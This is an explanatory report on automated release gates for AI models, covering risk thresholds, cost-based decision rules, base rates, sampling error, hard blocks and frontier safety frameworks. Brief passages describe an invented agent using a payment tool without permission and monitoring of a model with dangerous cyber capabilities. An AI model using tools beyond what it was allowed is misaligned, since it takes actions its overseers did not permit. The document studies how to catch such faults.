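# Blocking AI model releases with automated risk scores

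## How a risk score opens a violation or stops a release

A release gate is a checkpoint in an AI model's development that the model may pass only if it meets stated conditions. In an automatic gate, at least one condition is numerical. The developer tests the model and turns the results into a risk score, an indicator of how dangerous it would be to release the model. Software then compares the score with a threshold set in advance and tied to a particular action.

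If a model's score falls on the safe side of the threshold, the system logs it and the model moves on. Otherwise, the system opens a compliance violation, a recorded breach of an internal or legal rule that someone must answer for and close. The failure may also stop the pipeline, the series of automated steps that leads from raw data to a product in use. A hard block is a condition that stops release regardless of the other scores. Engineers then repair the fault, perhaps by changing the training data or adding a safeguard, and run the test again. The release can go ahead if the new score passes or if an authorised person grants an override, which is a decision to proceed despite the gate.

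A developer can have a violation without a block, in which case it may release the model before making the required repair. It can also have a block without a violation, which stops the release but gives nobody a recorded duty to fix the model.

### One failed check

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) built a system that automates much of this sequence. It uses the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a file format that the US government's FedRAMP programme requires for its security approvals of cloud services. They added 16 fields to make the format work for AI.

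Each rule in the system contains a metric's name, a comparison such as "greater than", and a threshold. It also records the stage at which the check runs, the risk it guards against, and the reason for the threshold. For a gender bias check, the reason might be the Four-Fifths Rule, a 1978 guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that sets the lowest acceptable ratio between two groups at 0.80. A compliance officer writes the rules in a file, and the developer adds two commands to the training code so that the software reads the rules.

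When the software reaches a rule, it looks up the metric in a library of 104 functions, computes the value, compares it with the threshold and records a finding of "satisfied" or "not satisfied". A failure automatically creates a risk record, which lists the metric, the value, the threshold and the groups affected, and an open repair item linked to that record. A separate field, the mode, determines whether the failure also stops the run. Monitor mode only logs the failure, warn mode sends an alert while the run continues, and block mode halts the run at the failed check.

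A trial of the system used a credit-scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records. Three of the five rules applied to the data before training and two to the finished model. In the results, "disparate impact" is the ratio between two groups' rates of positive outcomes, so 1 means the rates are equal, and "parity difference" is the gap between those rates.

| Stage | Check | Score | Limit | Result |
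|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | 0.429 | minimum 0.20 | pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact, gender | 0.818 | minimum 0.80 | pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact, age | 0.286 | minimum 0.50 | fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | minimum 0.70 | pass |
| After training | Parity difference, gender | 0.012 | maximum 0.10 | pass |

The age check failed by a wide margin, even though its limit was looser than the one for gender. The software opened the risk record and added the repair item. The authors write that block mode would halt training at this point, but in the trial it went ahead. They reweighted the training records to even out the treatment of men and women, which did nothing for age, and the repair item was still open at the end. They say a later cycle would deal with it before the product reached the market. The trial therefore covers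 the steps from the test to the recorded violation, but not the repair, a new test and release.

The paper also reports two different ratios for gender. The table gives 0.818, which clears the limit of 0.80, but the text gives 0.787, which would fail, based on rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. In block mode, the choice between these ratios determines whether the run stops, while in monitor mode the discrepancy is left to whoever reads the log.

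For their second trial, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues took a ready-made model that marks out 105 anatomical structures in CT scans and checked its accuracy separately by patients' age and gender. The software produced 37 rows of results, but the paper does not report the passes and failures among them. The lead author founded the company that maintains the software. The trials show that the software can be run on two quite different models, but the researchers did not test language models or measure whether the software keeps bad models away from users.

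### What the number measures

A bias ratio suits a lending model because it roughly measures what the rule forbids. With a general-purpose model, the feared harm may be an attack that someone else carries out with the model's help, which no test measures directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities on which a developer or regulator might set a threshold instead: training compute, capability and estimated risk.

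The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would offer.

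A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a limit on how far a system may raise the probability that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. OpenAI's 2023 framework, however, used the term "risk thresholds" for levels that it defined by capability.

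Compute is the easiest of these to measure because the developer can count the operations without testing the model, and can forecast the count before training begins. To measure capability, testers have to get the model to show what it can do. An estimate of risk needs all of that plus a judgement about who would misuse the model, how determined they would be and how well society's defences would hold.

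Compute is furthest from harm for much the same reason, since it leaves out all those other facts. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but both links are loose. A model that helps scientists find medicines might also help terrorists find toxins, and whether anyone is hurt depends on people and defences that the operation count does not measure.

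Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a different use for each quantity. Compute should be a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and capability thresholds should trigger safeguards. Estimated risk comes closest to what people care about, but they think the estimates are still too unreliable to do more than inform decisions. This compromise is awkward for anyone who wants an automatic gate, because compute, the easiest of the three for a machine to check without dispute, is also the least informative about harm.

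### Routine gates and gates for catastrophic dangers

The credit-scoring trial is one of many routine software gates that check error rates, bias, data quality or security every time a team trains or updates a model. These gates are meant to run without a meeting. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms. One design lets a model advance only when the required evidence satisfies the rules, which engineers call "fail-closed". Another, GovernAI, can quarantine or revoke a model that breaks a fairness threshold. A third requires human approval for high-risk models and uses a lighter process for low-risk ones.

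In their review, Nirujan and colleagues found many architectures and prototypes but few studies of long-term use in production. Two of the studies they reviewed examined open-source projects. One found that in 85 projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance and rarely recorded fairness measures, so a gate would often have no fairness score to act on. The other, a survey of 53,925 code repositories, found that tools for tracking experiments were far more common than tools for checking models after deployment.

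These findings also have limits. Open-source projects may differ from the private pipelines of banks or hospitals, where regulators demand more. The reviewers also had trouble agreeing on which studies to include. At the full-text stage, their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the conflicts by discussion. Another team might have chosen a somewhat different 44 studies. Still, the shortage of long-term production studies fits what the surveys of repositories found.

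Gates for catastrophic dangers work differently. They are part of frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers of the most capable models state which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

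Automated tests are only one part of this process. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations alongside "deep dives" by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards and can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening the protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

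Routine gates can rely on arithmetic, but these need a committee because nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes comparable to a bank's record of loan repayments. A bank can compare its model's predictions with those repayments and correct the threshold if it is wrong. The framework is partly meant to prevent harms that have never happened, so the developer has to judge what a test result would mean in the world from few past cases or none.

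OpenAI's model Astra shows how such a threshold works in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced after preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements and continued evaluating the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the company strengthened the safeguards for its release. Crossing the threshold thus led to stricter conditions and some pauses, but no permanent ban. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety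 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new version of the framework was coming, so the 2025 wording is best read as the rules at that time.

Even at a frontier developer, some controls are more automatic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI uses while it trains and tests its strongest models. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is mistaken. An ordinary alert threshold, by contrast, starts a closer human review but does not itself stop a release. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers.

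OpenAI's proposals from the autumn of 2026 take more than one approach. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, these would meet the standard of a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A score would be one piece of that evidence. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for capability thresholds shared by all developers. It named perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for them alongside other evaluations. Perplexity has some of the appeal of compute because it gives a single general number, but like compute it is only indirectly related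 to any particular harm. OpenAI accepts that applying such standards will take some judgement.

People disagree about how much human judgement to keep in the decision. Some would let a bad score block the release automatically. Others want the score to alert people, who then decide, and a third group would treat it only as evidence in a written safety argument. On any of these views, somebody must have the power to stop a release. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives that power to the company's leadership, which also bears the commercial cost of a delay. People also disagree about whether a body outside the company should hold it instead.

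## Choosing the threshold

A release gate can make two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks a model that was safe enough to release, and a miss lets through a model that was not. With any given test, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The standard way to choose the threshold is to compare how bad the two kinds of error would be.

### The cost rule

Suppose a model's score implies a probability p that the model is dangerous. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × F. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost of releasing is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

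block when p > F / (F + M)

If releasing a dangerous model is as bad as blocking a safe one, the developer should block any model with more than a 50% chance of being dangerous. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for machine-learning classifiers. It depends only on how many times worse a catastrophe is than a needless delay, so nobody has to put a dollar figure on a catastrophe if they can say how many needless delays they would accept to avoid one. Elkan also points out that the best decision may be to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

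Medicine has a version of this rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that people using it can easily count an outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. This happens if "having the disease" already means suffering the outcome that the treatment should prevent. The same mistake could happen at a release gate. Here a dangerous model is one that was not safe enough to release. Many such models would never cause a disaster, so M has to be the average harm from releasing one. If one dangerous release in a hundred ended in catastrophe, the catastrophe would add only a hundredth of its full harm to M.

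### Base rates

The probability p depends partly on the base rate, the share of dangerous models among those that reach the gate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate models, 2% are dangerous. The gate blocks 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Passed | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Of the 116 blocked models, 18 are dangerous. That is 15.5%, far above 1%, so the developer is right to block all 116 under the 1% rule. It is also right to release the others, of which 0.23% are dangerous. Even so, engineers who investigated the blocked models might well conclude that the gate was broken, because they would find that most of the models were safe.

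If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 99, the gate's errors add up to 98 + 198 = 296 units. Releasing all 1,000 models would result in a loss of 1,980 units, and blocking them all would result in a loss of 980.

The developer needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In this example, the gate's decisions are right whenever a miss is between about 5.4 and 441 times as bad. Below that range, a failed test is too weak a reason to block a release. Above it, even a model that passes is too risky to release on the basis of this test alone.

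A change in the base rate can do more damage. If only 10 models in 10,000 are dangerous, the same gate catches nine of them and blocks 999 safe ones. Less than 0.9% of the blocked models are then dangerous, which is below the 1% line. The gate's errors now cause a loss of 1,098 units, compared with 990 without a gate.

Developers can easily get the base rate wrong, because test sets often contain equal numbers of good and bad cases. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when only the base rate has changed. The developer converts the probability to odds, multiplies by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose a score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, was accurate on a test set in which half the models were dangerous. Where only 2% of models are dangerous, the odds fall to 4 to 49, or a probability of 7.5%.

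A good overall grade for a test can also mislead. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares two models that predict delays, using a standard measure of how well a score ranks cases across all possible thresholds. In an illustrative calculation with a million cases a month, 1% of them real delays, staff had time to review only 5,000 cases. The model with the better grade (0.77 against 0.75) caught 562 delays, while the other caught 603. The paper recommends applying the decision rule actually in use, counting the errors at one's own base rate, and weighing them by their consequences.

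The base rate can also be unfavourable in the opposite case, when nearly every candidate is flawed. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) considers a pool with 1,000 flawed candidates for every 10 good ones, where the developer wants 99% of released models to be good. Even if all 10 good ones pass, the developer can let through only about one in 10,000 flawed candidates.

### Sampling error

So far this report has treated the gate's error rates as known. In practice, a developer estimates a model's behaviour from a limited number of questions, so the estimate depends partly on luck.

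A rule might block the release of any model that gives harmful answers to 5% or more of test questions. The developer xAI has used a limit of this form for "restricted queries", according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. On a test of 200 questions, a model passes with nine or fewer harmful answers. A model's true rate is the rate it would show over an endless supply of similar questions. A model with a true rate of 4% should pass, but it will give 10 or more harmful answers on 28% of such tests and be blocked. A model with a true rate of 7% should fail, but it will pass 10% of the time.

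Increasing the number of questions to 2,000 while keeping the same limit reduces both error rates to below 2%. A model whose true rate is almost exactly at the limit can still be misclassified, however many questions are used, but a mistake about such a model matters less.

Tests of language models are also prone to error because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each prompt in 20 configurations with different random seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how varied the answers are). A single run matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt for 95% agreement, and more where the stakes are high.

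Developers often use a second language model to judge the answers, and this judge may also be wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a procedure that adjusts the pass mark to allow for the judge's mistakes. The user picks an acceptable risk of certifying an unreliable model, such as 5%, and the procedure keeps the risk within that limit even though the judge's accuracy is uncertain. If the judge is less accurate, the test must be larger to give a reliable model the same chance of passing.

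A developer can allow for sampling error by requiring a margin below the limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested the effect of such a margin on gates that decide when an AI system may act without human review. It drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 items each and set a threshold from each sample. In one English-language case with a 99% target, gates that relied on the sample's estimate alone missed the target 53% of the time. A rule with a margin for error missed it 3.4% of the time, but let the system handle only 344 of every 1,000 items on its own, compared with 631 without the margin.

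### Repeated and multiple tests

Developers can usually retest a model that fails. A retest is reasonable if the developer has repaired the model first, but each retest of an unchanged model is another chance to pass by luck. The model with a true rate of 7% passes a single 200-question test 10% of the time, but its chance of passing at least one of three independent tests is 27%. Pooling the three tests into one set of 600 questions, with the same 1-in-20 limit, would cut the chance of passing to about 2%. A gate therefore needs a rule about retests as well as a threshold, and the developer has to keep the failed results.

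Running many different checks makes it more likely that a safe model will be blocked. Suppose a safe model must pass 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it would be blocked about 64% of the time. The developer could bring the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5% by lowering each check's rate to 0.25%, but each check would then miss dangerous models more often.

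Real checks are rarely independent. Two tests of dangerous chemistry knowledge, for example, will tend to fail the same models. If all 20 checks always agreed, they would amount to one check, and the gate would stop a safe model 5% of the time. The true figure is between 5% and 64%, depending on how strongly the results are correlated. *The Price of Correlated Tests* models this correlation with a method banks use for loans that tend to default together. In its calculations, which use assumed values rather than data from a real release pipeline, misjudging the correlation by a factor of two changed the outcome more than requiring one more or one fewer passed test. This suggests that a developer who adds a check should find out how much it overlaps with the existing ones.

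### One line or a middle zone

Banking supervisors faced these problems in the 1990s and decided against a single threshold. Each day, a bank that uses its own model to measure market risk estimates a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Supervisors backtest the model by comparing these estimates with the bank's actual results. A day with a larger loss than estimated is an "exception". Over 250 trading days, an accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

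The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, lists the error rates for every possible cut-off. "Coverage" is the share of days on which losses stay within the model's figure, and an accurate model has 99% coverage.

| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | 98% coverage accepted | 97% coverage accepted | 95% coverage accepted |
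|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more exceptions | 91.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No row has low numbers throughout, because a cut-off that rarely rejects an accurate model accepts many poor ones. The difference between 99% and 97% coverage is not trivial. If trading results follow a bell curve, a model with 99% coverage has a loss figure nearly 25% larger than one with 97% coverage.

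The Committee therefore created three zones. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, where there is little cause for concern. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, where the result could come from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the model is almost certainly faulty. The number of exceptions also affects a multiplier that helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone.

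Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors were to presume that the capital requirement for a bank in the amber zone (then called yellow) should rise unless the bank could show that its model was sound, for example with backtests of separate parts of its trading. The Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". In the red zone the increase was to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in how markets behave.

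The boundaries are based on how an accurate model would behave, without an explicit estimate of the harm from misclassification. Amber begins at the lowest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and red begins where that chance reaches 99.99%. Many inaccurate models can still pass, since a model with 98% coverage lands in the green zone 43.9% of the time. This is a smaller problem for a bank than for an AI developer, because bank supervisors repeat the count every quarter, while a release gate may test a model only once before it reaches the public.

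The cost rule can also produce two thresholds with a middle zone between them. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives such thresholds for a doctor who can order another test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the higher one, and order the test in between, where it is worth its costs and risks.

For a release gate, suppose again that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. A further test catches 90% of dangerous models, wrongly fails 10% of safe ones and costs a fifth as much as a false alarm. With the cost of a false alarm as one unit, the expected costs of the three options are:

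- releasing now: 99p
- blocking now: 1 − p
- testing, then following the result: 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × 99p

Testing is the cheapest option when p is between about 0.34% and 6.5%. This range replaces the single 1% threshold, and a cheaper test would widen it. In the earlier example, a candidate starts at the base rate of 2%, so the developer should test it. The result moves p to either 15.5% or 0.23%. Both values are outside the range, so a second test of the same quality would not be worth its price.

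A middle zone, where more evidence is gathered before deciding, is worthwhile only if the extra test costs little enough compared with a wrong decision. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) examined decisions about materials based on predictions of their band gap, an electrical property. Acting on the benchmark alone produced wrong decisions for 20.3% of candidates. A workflow that decided only the clear cases and gathered more evidence on the rest cut this to 0.128%, but it could decide just 2.46% of cases immediately. It was still cheaper if one extra measurement cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. On a second dataset, Tox21, the break-even point was only 1.18%.

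*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that companies deploying generative AI use two thresholds, which the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on before they see any results. A model that scores between the two may go into use with closer review or a narrower scope, and with a commitment to reach the stricter threshold by a set date. The company compares the thresholds with the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the test results. If the interval spans both thresholds, the company collects more samples before it decides.

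### A threshold set by cost: drug trials

Researchers have put numbers into the cost rule for drug trials. By convention, a trial allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In release-gate terms, approving an ineffective drug is a miss and rejecting an effective one is a false alarm.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict US trials should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), a working paper of the same title, explains the method in detail. They measured harm per patient on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The harm from an ineffective drug comes from its side effects, which they put at 0.07 for every disease. The harm from rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease that patients go on suffering, which they estimated from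 US deaths and disability in 2010.

They assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. They also counted costs that arise during the trial, when some patients may be taking a useless drug or everyone else may be waiting for a useful one. Then they searched for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing for an ineffective drug |
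|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The simple cost rule explains most of this pattern. For pancreatic cancer, a regulator should approve a drug once the probability that it works exceeds 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%. For prostate cancer, the figure is about 58%. A regulator who approves drugs with a 9% chance of working will approve many that don't work, so the best error rate for pancreatic cancer is more than ten times the conventional one. The 2019 version gives a best error rate of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

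The exact figures depend on rough inputs. An experimental cancer drug may well do more harm than the average side effect of medical treatment, and a 50% chance of success is a convention of trial design. The more secure finding is that a single threshold for all diseases is too strict for some and too lenient for others.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find the disease for which the conventional 2.5% would be the best choice. It would have about 15,000 to 25,000 patients and a severity of 0.02 to 0.04. Chronic kidney disease, the mildest of the 25 diseases they studied, has a severity of 0.04. Any threshold implies some view of how harmful each kind of error is, even if the people who chose it didn't have that view in mind.

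### What the rule cannot supply

The drug calculation was possible because public health agencies had already counted the deaths and disabilities. For AI releases, the developer has to use other sources to work out how bad each kind of error would be, the base rate and a usable probability.

People disagree about how bad each kind of error is partly because the errors affect different people. Montazerhodjat and Lo remark that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company that fears lawsuits. In AI, the developer loses money from a false alarm, while much of the harm from a miss may fall on strangers. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs that somebody has to settle before choosing an acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of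 these.

One option is to show how much the threshold depends on the cost ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the cost rule to the decision of whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal allocation sequence, and reports results for seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9. Across that range, the threshold falls from 91% to 10%.

Another response is to choose a threshold by agreement. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a series of gates for deciding which bank jobs to automate. Four of the gates measure different risks, from lost expertise to damaged public trust, and all four use a threshold of 0.70. Experts at Santander AI Lab chose the weights behind the scores by consensus, and *When Not to Automate* describes these weights as a governance choice. A uniform threshold is simple to explain, but under the cost rule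 it makes sense only if the relative harm of the two errors is the same for every risk.

The base rate is harder to estimate for events that have never happened. Suppose a developer has released 100 comparable models without a disaster. If the true chance of disaster were 3% per release, a clean record would still occur about one time in 20. To rule out a 1% chance with the same confidence, the developer would need 299 clean releases and would have to assume that the next model resembled the earlier ones, which is doubtful because new models are more capable.

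Testing can replace some of the missing history, but rare harms require enormous tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the cost rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It assumes that an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and that, before testing, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model misbehaves once in 100 attempts, at least 915 attempts without misbehaviour are needed to justify release. The minimum rises to 9,204 attempts if it misbehaves once in 1,000, and to 92,097 if it misbehaves once in 10,000. The paper describes 915 attempts as well within current practice and 92,097 as infeasible.

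Finally, the cost rule needs a calibrated score, meaning that about 5% of the models given a 5% probability of danger are dangerous. The formula works well when the score is calibrated. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested this on requests in Portuguese, where a wrong automatic action cost as much as ten human reviews. Since a review costs the same whatever it finds, the system should act alone only when it is at least 90% sure. For one calibrated system, that threshold gave an average cost of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to past data.

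Many scores rank cases correctly without being calibrated. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too extreme. His remedy is to find the best threshold by experiment, which requires cases whose true outcome is known. Most safety scores are even less suited to the rule, because they are not probabilities of danger. A model that answers 5% of restricted queries does not therefore have a 5% chance of being dangerous, so its developer cannot compare that figure with the 1% threshold. To convert the answer rate into a probability of danger, the developer would need to know how often models with similar rates had turned out to be unsafe.

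## The view that the score should block release by itself

With the most automatic kind of gate, a score on the wrong side of the threshold stops the release until a new test gives a better result, and the developer has nobody to persuade otherwise. People who favour such a gate can admit that the threshold is rough and that it will sometimes block a safe model. They worry more about a company with a finished product, a launch date and a bad test result, because that company has a strong incentive to decide that the result doesn't matter.

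### Fixing the limit in advance

Koessler and colleagues set out the main arguments for choosing a limit on risk before estimating the risk, although they would let the limit inform a decision rather than settle it. The first argument is that choosing the limit early guards against motivated reasoning. Once a company has seen an estimate, it has a strong incentive to argue that this level of risk was acceptable all along. If it had set a limit beforehand, it would have to break its own rule to make that argument.

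A limit also makes a result harder to ignore. Without one, a company can commission a risk estimate, file it and release the model anyway. A rule such as "above this number, we do not release" commits the company to act on the estimate.

Another argument is consistency. A company that measures the danger from cyberattacks and from biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can apply the same limit to both. If it sets a separate capability threshold for each, it may unknowingly accept far more risk in one area than in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit by estimating its risks in one unit and spending its safety budget accordingly, so consistency supports using a common unit more than it supports automatic blocking.

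A limit on total risk also stays the same when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. Many developers would rather count only the "marginal" risk, the risk their model adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger. But they warn that if each developer counts the models it expects competitors to release as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

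The final argument is that outsiders can check a number. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a developer has broken a commitment.

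If a company publishes a numerical limit, anyone can compare two versions of its framework and see whether the company has relaxed it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They scored documents rather than conduct, so a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully, but outsiders have little way to know.

A numerical threshold would also make legal violations easier to identify. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised to release only models that answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions, and released one that answered 6%, it would clearly have violated its framework. However, this also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks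 vague.

The commitment usually takes an "if-then" form. Stelling and colleagues describe two thresholds, one for a measure of risk and one for a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the risk measure reaches its threshold and the safeguards can't reach theirs, the developer pauses until they can. The developer can therefore lift the block by building better safeguards.

Other industries already have risk limits that apply regardless of cost. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", however much it would cost to reduce. A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these values, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

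These precedents show that an industry can work under a hard limit, but not where to set it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Nuclear regulators can also draw on decades of engineering data to estimate risk. An AI developer has much more freedom in how it estimates risk, and a binding limit gives it a reason to make the estimate low.

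### Why some faults block release whatever the average

A developer usually has several scores for a model and has to combine them. If the developer averages them, good scores can hide one fault that should rule out release. A hard block prevents this by keeping that fault out of the average and stopping release because of it alone.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, describes a scheme that uses both methods. It is for AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions on someone's behalf, and it belongs to a product from ProofAgent.ai, where Bousetouane works. The scheme gives an agent four scores from 0 to 100:

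- Evaluation covers how the agent behaved in tests.
- Context covers the quality of its instructions, tools and background information.
- Compliance covers the evidence that it meets the applicable rules.
- Governance covers whether the organisation has an owner for the agent, monitors it and can withdraw it.

The scheme combines the four scores with a geometric mean. With equal weights, this is the fourth root of their product. A low score lowers a geometric mean more than it would an ordinary average. The developer then checks a list of hard blocks, and if any of them applies, the scheme caps the final score just below the minimum for release.

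Suppose an agent needs a score of 70 to be released with caveats and 85 to be released without them, and the cap is 69. These numbers and the two agents below are invented.

| | Evaluation | Context | Compliance | Governance | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 90 | 92 | 40 | 79.3 | 74.9 | 69 |
| Agent B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 69 |

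Agent A behaves well, but nobody at the company has the job of shutting it down if something goes wrong. The geometric mean of its scores is about four points below the ordinary average, but still above 70. Its governance score would have to fall to about 30 before the geometric mean alone stopped the release. The hard block for an unresolved governance problem stops the release at once.

In one test, Agent B used a payment tool without permission, but none of the four scores shows this fault. Evaluation has six parts, and if the developer simply averages them, five scores of 98 and a tool-use score of 50 come to 90. Taking the geometric mean of the four scores doesn't reveal the fault, because the first average has already hidden it, so only the hard block for tool misuse catches it.

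The scheme is also fail-closed, so an agent stays capped if the developer has too little evidence for any of the four scores. Otherwise, a team could improve its chances by skipping a test it expected to fail.

Bousetouane lists eight kinds of hard block, and only some of them are arithmetic checks. For example, software can check whether an agent's resistance to making things up is below a required minimum. But a person has to judge whether a use is prohibited, whether a safety failure is critical, and whether a governance problem has been resolved. A company could therefore follow the scheme exactly and still argue about whether a hard block applied.

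Each added hard block also makes it more likely that a safe model will be stopped. In the earlier calculation, 20 independent checks blocked a safe model 64% of the time. This is a reason to reserve hard blocks for faults that no strength elsewhere could offset.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has put numbers of this kind in a frontier safety framework. Its 2025 framework set a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK as a condition of release. It also required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

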